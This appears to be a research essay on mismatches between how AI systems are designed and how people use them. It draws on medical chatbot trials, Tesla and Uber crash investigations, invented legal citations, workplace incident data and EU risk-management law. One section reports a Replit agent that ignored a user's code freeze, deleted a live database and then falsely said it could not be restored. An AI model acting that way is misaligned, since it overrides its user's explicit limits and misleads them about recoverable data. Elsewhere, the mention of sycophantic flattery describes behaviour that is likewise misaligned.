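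Exam scores largely failed to predict where users would do well. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of these exam scores are rough, since MedQA had only six suitable questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, but the mismatch was too wide to be explained by the small number of questions alone.

An exam question gives the model the facts of the case in medical language and a short list of possible answers. In the trial, participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and then which suggestions to believe, and most of what went wrong happened in these steps, which exam questions leave out. There was also a distribution shift, because participants worded their messages differently from exam questions.

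Simulated patients did far better than real people using the same models, even though a test that includes conversation should come closer to real use. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language and invent no new symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time.

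Simulated patients were also poor at showing which scenarios would cause trouble. When they did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing the right course of action, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were just ten scenarios per model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real participants varied much more, presumably because they noticed different symptoms and asked different questions, whereas one model was playing all the simulated patients.

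Much the same thing happens outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into tasks that people could solve by chatting with GPT-4o or a small version of Llama 3.1. When the researchers tested the models in the usual way, by asking for only the letter of the right answer, the models' scores differed from those of people using them by 21 points on average. Letting the models answer freely reduced the gap to 10 points. Even then, a model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted its users' accuracy on that question, with a correlation of about 0.45. The researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if users simply got the answers the model could give.

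GPT-4o beat the small Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. People described the problems less clearly than the test did, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage. They also sometimes caught errors, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. A deployer who paid extra for GPT-4o because of its test score would have got a much smaller improvement than the test showed.

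The study's results are more encouraging about AI help than the medical trial's. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people working without it, though worse than GPT-4o alone. But it was easier for AI help to show a benefit in this study, because people working without it were not supposed to look anything up, whereas the medical control group could search the web.

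Simulated users may still be useful. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of their data, its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions rose by 22 to 26 points. A developer would first need many conversations with real people to train the simulator, so this approach can extend human testing but not replace it.

### Real patients, newer models and longer use

The medical trial is open to objection because its participants were acting, its models date from 2024, and each person had only one or two short conversations.

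Acting could have biased the results in either direction. Someone who only reads about a pain may leave out a detail that a person in pain would mention first. But participants had a written list of their symptoms, which real patients do not, and they were not frightened. They were paid £2.25 and had little at stake.

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed on the same measure. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether users would benefit. Several 2026 studies help with parts of the question, but they all used models from 2025 or earlier, apart from one test of a product launched in January 2026.

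The largest study deals with how models get information from users. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, which according to the researchers is how all the major consumer chatbots work. The other four drew out more information, for example by asking the questions medical students learn to ask about where a symptom is, when it started and what makes it worse.

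The four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average. Their five suggestions included the right diagnosis roughly 72% to 78% of the time, judged against what participants said a doctor or other professional had told them. Versions that chose their own questions did about as well as those that followed the medical script.

This is good evidence that part of the gap is a design problem, and that a chatbot can compensate for what users don't know they should mention. But the 78%, compared with the 34.5% in the British trial, doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the Google study scored the chatbot's list and not what people concluded from it. The closest British figures are the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, though the illnesses and scoring method were different. More than half of the loss in the British trial came after the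 model had made its suggestions, when people had to choose among them.

In another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked adults in the United States how prepared they felt for a medical appointment after using a chatbot. Some used a plain chatbot, while others used one built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but instructed to gather background, explain what to expect, answer questions and draw up topics to raise, in a fixed order. The structured group said they felt prepared in 73.8% of responses, compared with 57.0% for the plain group. They were also more confident about what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%).

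Doctors who reviewed a sample of the conversations, without knowing how the study worked, also preferred the structured chatbot. They rated its preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of cases, against 50.6% for the plain one. But their ratings did not correlate significantly with how well prepared the patients felt, so user satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the content. The survey results come from 460 of the 866 conversations, only 79 of them with the plain chatbot.

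Neither Google study included a group without AI or tested whether people chose the right care. This is a common weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of published studies, found that the evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice comes mostly from what they say they intend to do.

The models themselves may still have difficulty choosing a course of action. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports on OpenAI's consumer health product, released in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 written cases under varying conditions and collected 960 responses. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice, mostly towards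 less urgent care, if the description included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms, as a real patient's account might. But no patients took part, so by the logic of the British trial these figures can't be used to predict what users would do.

Two studies of novices doing biology tasks address the objection about short use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people did tasks on paper or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with access to several leading models from 2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models working alone often did better still. Even with more time, people did not learn to get the models' full performance.

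Work in a physical laboratory went less well. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices four hours of training in using language models, then followed them for eight weeks. The main series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (four people) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (five people). These are too few people to rule out a useful benefit from AI. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

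Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Long use seems to have lowered users' expectations, and the people without AI had no way to test theirs.

### Breast screening in Sweden

AI support has a much better record in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The software fitted into a fixed procedure. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also supported the radiologists in reading them.

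Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Doctors diagnosed the rest, known as interval cancers, between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the software helped radiologists find more cancers without missing more, but it is less clear how many of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused problems before the next screening.

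The difference between the Swedish and British results is hard to attribute to what the users knew, because almost everything else differed too. The radiologists had a program with one job and a procedure for using it, so their picture of the system was probably much closer to its designers' than that of someone typing symptoms into a chat window. But a mammogram also reaches the software complete and in a standard format, without a patient having to decide what to include. Unlike most of the British participants, who could not judge a diagnosis, the radiologists could judge the scan for themselves. The software also affected the results by determining which scans got a second reader, whatever the radiologists believed about it.

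Whether AI helps may depend most on the kind of task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates spotting things in images from open-ended reasoning about a patient. It reports the strongest evidence of benefit in two image tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy.

A trial in Kenya found no clear improvement in patient outcomes when medical staff used AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics used an electronic records system with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with AI, but the difference was not significant. Because failures were so rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

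The Kenyan clinicians had medical training and used the AI inside their ordinary records system, but their patients, unlike the Swedish women, did not measurably benefit. Mental models might explain some or none of that difference. To find out, researchers would have to give similar users the same system for the same task and vary only what those users were told about it.

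## What do accidents and incident records show about the gap?

Crashes of partly automated cars provide the most detailed evidence because the cars record what both the software and the driver did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign legal fault, closely investigated two fatal crashes. Records of other AI incidents are much less detailed, and most rely on news reports or later accounts from the people involved.

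### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S drove into the side of its trailer. The car passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering that needs a person to watch the road.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic. This was normal at the time. When the federal regulator surveyed a dozen manufacturers, none reported designing automatic braking for crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on "highways and limited-access roads", to stay fully attentive and to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Traffic enters and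 leaves limited-access roads by ramps, so no vehicles should cross them. The designers were therefore relying on drivers to avoid using Autopilot where traffic might cross, and to be watching the road if they did use it there.

The car enforced neither condition. It could identify the type of road from GPS and map data, but it let the driver use Autopilot on roads that the manual excluded. The road at Williston has ordinary junctions, yet Tesla's software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed cruising at up to 90 mph. The system judged whether the driver was paying attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph it waited between one and five minutes before its first warning, and at lower speeds it usually gave none.

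Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A message to hold the wheel appeared seven times. A chime followed six of those messages, and each time he touched the wheel before a second, louder chime sounded. Just under two minutes before the crash, he set the speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. He never braked or steered away, although he could have seen the truck for up to ten seconds.

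The NTSB concluded that the driver relied too much on the automation and that his pattern of use showed "a lack of understanding of system limitations". The evidence that he relied too much is stronger than the evidence that he misunderstood the system. The investigators wrote that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and they could not establish why he was inattentive. The data would look the same whether he expected the car to stop for a crossing truck or knew that it might not and took the chance. He had eight speeding offences in about five years, so it is at least plausible that he knowingly took the risk.

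His experience with the car could also have misled him. The manual required hands on the wheel at all times, but the system accepted a touch every few minutes, so an owner who went by what the car allowed would have learned the looser rule. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, added in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual and that this road was arguably a highway anyway. He also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead ordinary people to conclude that they don't need to pay attention, whereas airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying. He based this view on his knowledge of aviation, since the investigation did not survey Tesla owners.

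The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Tesla's first public statement, which Dobbe quotes, attributed the failure to brake to a white trailer against a brightly lit sky. But a Model S also did not respond effectively to crossing vehicles when the regulator tested it on a track. An owner who accepted Tesla's explanation would have kept believing that the car could normally detect a crossing truck.

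### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The operator was a trained employee, and the NTSB ruled out ignorance of the system as a factor.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The software classified each object it detected, for example as a vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and usually assigned it a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and its previous positions.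 But it gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and it ignored an object's previous positions whenever the object's class changed. The software kept changing the class of a person walking beside a bicycle at night, so it lost the evidence that the person was moving across the road.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
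| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Was looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a stationary bicycle outside the car's path | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
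| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It no longer could, so the car only began to slow down. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

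All this left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had completed about three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and had been round the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB attributed her behaviour to automation complacency, a typical effect in which people monitor an automated system less well than they should, especially if it seldom fails. Making a system more reliable can therefore make people supervise it less well. People can be complacent in this way even when they can describe the system's limitations correctly. The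 operator could have said that the software might miss a pedestrian, and still have behaved as if it would not happen that night.

Uber's own assumptions were wrong too, and the company had the evidence to correct them. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the training course used motorised dummies to simulate them. The course's designers therefore knew to expect jaywalkers, but the software did not take them into account. Uber had also assumed that operators would watch the road, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked the in-car videos. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

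The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

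### The 2025 verdict against Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for another Autopilot crash. In April 2019 a Model S had driven through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing next to it and badly injuring her companion. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Unlike the Williston driver, he survived and could testify about his mental model, which was that the car would help him if he made a mistake. But his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

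The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

### Were the drivers to blame?

Leveson holds that an operator's error is a product of the environment, so the way to reduce such errors is to change the environment. Dobbe explains that Leveson also warns of hindsight bias. Investigators who know how an accident ended tend to ask what the operator did wrong, when they should ask what made sense to the operator at the time. An obvious objection is that these drivers had clear instructions and did not follow them.

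US authorities seemed to split along these lines after Williston. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect in Autopilot or the automatic brakes. The trucking magazine Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017) said that the agency blamed the driver's inattention, although the headline said it blamed Autopilot's limitations. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, was more critical of the company. "The system gave far too much leeway to the driver to divert his attention," he said, according to Good Morning America.

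The two agencies largely agreed on the facts. The regulator found no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. The NTSB asked whether a design that worked only with an attentive driver was good enough, given how people behave. A system can perform as designed even when the design is not good enough, which is much the same distinction Leveson draws between reliable software and safe software.

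If the environment shapes behaviour as strongly as Leveson thinks, different people in the same position should make similar mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. Uber's 18 phone violations show that the Tempe operator was not the only one to break the rule. The NTSB also identified inattention and overreliance on automation in a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, and the Key Largo driver's testimony fits the same pattern. But investigators study crashes and have no matching record of drivers who used the same systems and kept watching. Uber usually checked its videos only after someone reported a possible violation, so nobody knows what share of its operators obeyed the rule. These cases suggest that the problem was not limited to one careless person, but they do not show how much of the behaviour the environment explains.

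Hindsight bias is easier to check for in the Tempe crash than in the Williston crash. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds without incident, and no investigator would have noticed if the later collision had not happened. But Uber had already banned phones, so the criticism of her conduct does not depend on the outcome. Neither does the criticism of Uber for leaving jaywalkers out of its software, because the company was already teaching its operators to expect them.

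The argument about warnings also fits Tempe better, because the rule there was simple and the operator knew it. At Williston, the most important limits were in a ten-page section of the manual with 16 warnings and four cautions, and nobody knows whether the driver had read it. He certainly received messages to hold the steering wheel, and he did so briefly each time. The messages did not mention crossing traffic, so a driver who obeyed them all could still have believed that the car would brake for a truck.

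Both positions can be right, because more than one party can be to blame. The operator at Tempe broke a rule that she understood, and Uber relied on that rule despite evidence that people were breaking it. Leveson's approach is more useful for preventing the next crash, though, because a company can change every car's software much more reliably than every driver's habits. Uber later simulated the Tempe crash with revised software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own repair, but the changes concerned the faults that the investigators had found. Legal duties to foresee misuse rest on similar reasoning.

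### Court filings with invented cases

A lawyer who cites a court decision that does not exist is easy to catch, because the other side and the judge will look it up, so these incidents are better documented than most mistakes with chatbots. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total must be much higher now. Many entries involve people representing themselves.

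*Mata v. Avianca*, the first case to attract wide attention, provides unusually direct evidence of a user's mental model. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief that relied on decisions it had made up. At a hearing in 2023, he testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He had been using it as if it were a search engine, which may return irrelevant or outdated cases, but only ones that somebody has published. He had even asked whether one of the decisions was real, and ChatGPT said yes.

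The judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also stressed that the two kept standing by the decisions after the court questioned whether those decisions existed.

The High Court of England and Wales went further in June 2025, when it considered two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research, and that lawyers must check their output against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. The judges also said that plenty of guidance already existed but was not enough on its own, and they asked the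 heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure that people followed it. The court held individuals responsible but, rather like Leveson, also looked to their working environment for a remedy.

A specialised product can encourage a different mistake. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, by De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), describes a South African legal team that used a tool called Legal Genius AI for an urgent filing. The tool had allegedly been trained on South African precedents, but it still produced fictitious case law. Training on real judgments may improve a language model's knowledge of the law, but the model can still produce false citations. A lawyer who knew that ChatGPT makes up cases could therefore have had a plausible reason to trust this product.

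An invented citation in a court filing has become weaker evidence that the lawyer misunderstood the chatbot, because the problem is now better known. In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly claim not to know that chatbots make things up. A lawyer who files an invented citation today may know this and have skipped the check to save time. The filing looks the same either way, much as the Williston data fit both a driver who misunderstood Autopilot and one who knowingly took a risk.

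### An agent that ignored a freeze

The WildChat users described earlier thought a chatbot had abilities it lacked. With AI agents, which can run commands as well as write text, people can also wrongly believe that the system is unable to do something.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent, sometimes in capital letters, not to alter anything without permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had treated the freeze as a restriction on the agent, but it was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. He wrote afterwards that products of this kind offered no way to enforce a freeze.

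The agent then wrote that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Had he accepted the agent's answer, he would have lost recoverable data. The agent's statements about itself and its surroundings were no more reliable than those of the older chatbots.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and said it should never be possible. The company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. His response suggests that the company had also misunderstood its product, since the product lacked a limit he thought it should have. The details come mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and no independent body examined the logs. The evidence is therefore much weaker than in the two NTSB investigations, although both parties agree that the deletion happened.

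A human contractor told to "change nothing" would probably have stopped, which may be why people expect such an instruction to work. But telling an agent not to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it, and a user who sees only a chat window can't easily tell whether the product has removed that ability.

### The workplace incident study

Individual cases cannot show how common such mismatches are. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the systems involved in workplace incidents with the kind of system workers say they want. They conclude that 83% of the incidents stemmed from a mismatch, and that developers' design choices could account for 74% of the mismatched tasks. The meaning of both figures depends heavily on how the researchers obtained them.

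They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection in which users submit incidents, mostly with news stories as evidence, and editors review them. OpenAI's GPT-5 then did most of the sorting:

| Incidents | How the researchers arrived at them |
|---|---|
| 1,256 | All incidents in the database up to November 2025 |
| 286 | GPT-5 judged that the incident happened at work |
| 214 | GPT-5 matched the incident to at least one of 171 job tasks |
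| 179 | GPT-5 judged that a trait workers did not want had led to the incident |

Separately, 202 workers and 197 developers rated how an AI system should behave on tasks they knew. They used five-point scales for 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. For each incident, GPT-5 then judged whether the system had shown each trait when the worker needed its opposite, and whether the incident would still have happened without that trait. The researchers counted a mismatch as having caused the incident if GPT-5 answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and workers in the survey had preferred the opposite trait.

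In the legal cases, workers wanted a practical system, but the one they used was imaginative and made up references. Human resources staff wanted explainable decisions and got fast ones. In one incident, Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers automated dismissals based largely on punctuality and could not allow for traffic or bad weather. Incidents with overly fast systems became less common over time, while those with overly imaginative systems increased after 2022, when generative AI spread.

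The most common mismatch casts doubt on the headline figure. In 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". The instructions to GPT-5 defined basic as fast and simple even if less perfect, and precise as highly skilled. Almost any serious error by an AI system could count as basic under that definition, so much of the mismatch the study found may just be workers preferring systems that don't make mistakes. A mismatch on any one of 12 trait pairs was also enough for an incident to count.

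The selection of incidents also pushes the 83% figure up. An incident was matched to a task only if GPT-5 classified the system's work on that task as the main source of the incident. Cases in which the AI played a smaller part were therefore excluded before the researchers asked whether its behaviour was to blame.

Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's answers for 100 incidents at each stage and rewrote the first two sets of instructions until agreement was high. For judgements about causes, agreement between the researchers and GPT-5 reached 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the researchers saw GPT-5's answers before judging them, which may have made them more likely to agree, and both they and GPT-5 relied on news stories. Agreement about how to read those stories cannot show what would have happened if the system had been different, and the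 researchers accept that their method does not establish causes as an experiment would.

The 74% figure is weaker still. The "developers" were US survey respondents with AI expertise, who had not necessarily built any of the systems in the incidents. If their preferences differed from the workers' by more than half a point on the relevant scale, the researchers treated the mismatch as one that developers might have designed in. This shows that technical staff and other workers have different priorities, but not who caused a particular incident. There is some direct evidence for Amazon Flex, where an engineer told a journalist that the programme's "benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". Most of the other attributions rest only on the survey.

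Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives the 74% as a share of 378 task occurrences, counting a task once for every incident in which it appears, but it attributes 293 of these to developers, which would be 77.5%. The abstract refers to 1,524 incident reports, but the body counts 6,163 news reports for the full set of incidents and 1,387 for those at work. The share of incidents with a mismatch appears as both 83.4% and 83.6%, and 179 out of 214 is 83.6%. None of these inconsistencies changes the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

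Even with perfect numbers, the study would measure preferences rather than mental models. Two lawyers who want a precise tool would give the same survey answers even if one knows the current tool is imprecise and the other wrongly believes it is precise. The results are therefore evidence about the gap in what designers and users think a system is for, and much weaker evidence about the gap in how they expect it to behave.

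News reports also miss harms that nobody notices or complains about. Systems that were too polite to be honest accounted for only 0.4% of the mismatches, even though the database covers the year of OpenAI's sycophantic update. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues warn against taking comfort in the low figure, because such failures take time to surface and may never make the news. A worker who gets flattering feedback on bad work has no reason to file an incident report.

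The database has no record of ordinary use without incident either. On most days, workers may get systems that are more basic than they would like, and usually nothing goes wrong. To find out whether a mismatch raises the risk of an incident, researchers would need to know how often the same mismatch occurs without one. The NTSB had this problem after the Williston crash, when it wanted to know whether automated driving systems made roads safer. It recommended that manufacturers report the number of miles driven with the systems switched on, because crash counts are hard to interpret without the mileage.

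## How can a hazard analysis cover unintended use and misuse?

Incident records show only harm that has already happened and been noticed. Before a system goes into use, its designers can start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to the actions and false beliefs that could cause it. STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, does this systematically and can reveal dangers even when every part of the system works as specified. Designers don't need to list everything users might do, but they do need a broad idea of which uses to consider.

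### What EU law requires

The AI Act sets a minimum for the hazard analysis of some systems. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. Reasonably foreseeable misuse can come from people or from other systems, including other AI systems. A shop with a chatbot should therefore expect messages from customers' AI assistants as well as from customers.

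Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management system. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of intended use, evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) analysed the 2021 draft and described Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover areas such as data and human oversight. Some risks will remain even if a provider meets all those requirements, and Article 9 requires providers to look for these risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

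This duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed a delay until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys. According to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, technical standards and national supervision were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

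Even when it applies, Article 9 will not cover every system that people foreseeably misuse. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider chooses. The 2026 amendment makes this explicit for AI used as a safety component, which the provider must intend to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or more efficient service do not count as safety components. A shop's chatbot for opening hours would therefore probably fall outside Article 9, even if many customers asked it about medicines.

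The amendment also gives some guidance on deliberate misuse. Under its ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, providers' safeguards must account for foreseeable ways to bypass them "without significant technical modification". This includes rewording a request until it works, but probably not retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. The rule applies only to this ban, but developers of other systems could sensibly use the same distinction.

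### Overreliance, neglect and abuse

Researchers who study automation use the word "misuse" differently from the AI Act. In a well-known 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Applied to a pharmacy chain's chatbot, the terms mean roughly this:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People use the system as its designers intended | A customer asks when a branch closes |
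| Misuse | People rely on the system too much | A customer lets their last tablets run out because the chatbot showed more in stock |
| Disuse | People neglect a system that would help them | A customer ignores a correct stock figure because an earlier one was wrong |
| Abuse | An organisation automates a task without enough regard for the people affected | The chain closes its telephone line because the chatbot answers most questions |

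The customer who runs out of tablets has misused the chatbot in Parasuraman and Riley's sense but not in the Act's, because the chatbot is intended for checking stock. Under Article 9, this would be a risk of intended use. Developers who looked only for uses outside the intended purpose would miss this risk and most disuse.

One design flaw can cause both overreliance and neglect. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an AI system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and the system makes a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop reading the recommendations (disuse) or start accepting them without understanding them (misuse). Training controllers to trust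 the system more might reduce disuse but would probably increase misuse, while clearer recommendations could reduce both.

Larwood and colleagues suggest that, for each piece of information the system gives a person, analysts ask whether the person intends to use it as the designer intended. This directly compares the user's model of what the system is for with the designer's. Their airport is hypothetical, but a real incident in 2023 inspired it. A busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

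### Misuse cases

Software developers often write use cases, which are short descriptions of what a user wants to do and how the system responds. A misuse case describes a way someone could cause harm with the system. In the pharmacy example, a parent might ask how much of an adult painkiller to give a child, or a man might pretend to be a customer's son to find out what medicine she has ordered.

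*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) uses "misuse case" and "abuse case" interchangeably, for both malicious and accidental misuse. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" differently, for cases where the organisation is at fault. Treating malicious and accidental misuse together is practical because one safeguard can often deal with both. For instance, a program that accepts only valid order numbers stops some attacks and some typing errors.

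Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for misuse cases at every major stage, from planning and data collection to monitoring and retirement. Developers should revisit the list at key milestones or at regular intervals, such as yearly. They should also look for helpful uses that customers might attempt but the organisation never planned, because a system designed for a low-risk task can become much riskier if people use it for a more sensitive one. For example, customers who ask about doses are not attacking anything, and a correct answer might help them.

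The guidance also recommends including people from product development, operations, user experience, policy, ethics and security, but makes staff who deal with the public optional. That seems backwards for a pharmacy, where the people behind the counter hear every day what customers want to know about their medicines.

Any list of misuse cases will be incomplete, and even a long one does not show designers which cases matter most or what would have to go wrong for each to cause harm. STPA helps answer both questions because analysts start by identifying the harms.

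### Losses and hazards in the pharmacy example

Suppose the chain's chatbot is meant to answer questions about stock and opening hours. A software firm built it on a general-purpose language model and gave it the branches' hours, the stock database and the leaflets packed with each medicine, so that it can describe the products. Customers start asking how many tablets they can take. An older chatbot with scripted replies would have said it did not understand. A language model can respond to almost anything, so people can use it for tasks it was not designed for.

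The example is invented, but the steps follow the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which can be anything that matters to the people with a stake in the system:

- **L1:** injury to a customer, or a customer's death
- **L2:** exposure of a customer's health information
- **L3:** loss of customers' trust in the chain

A loss should not name a cause, such as "software error", because that would narrow the search too early.

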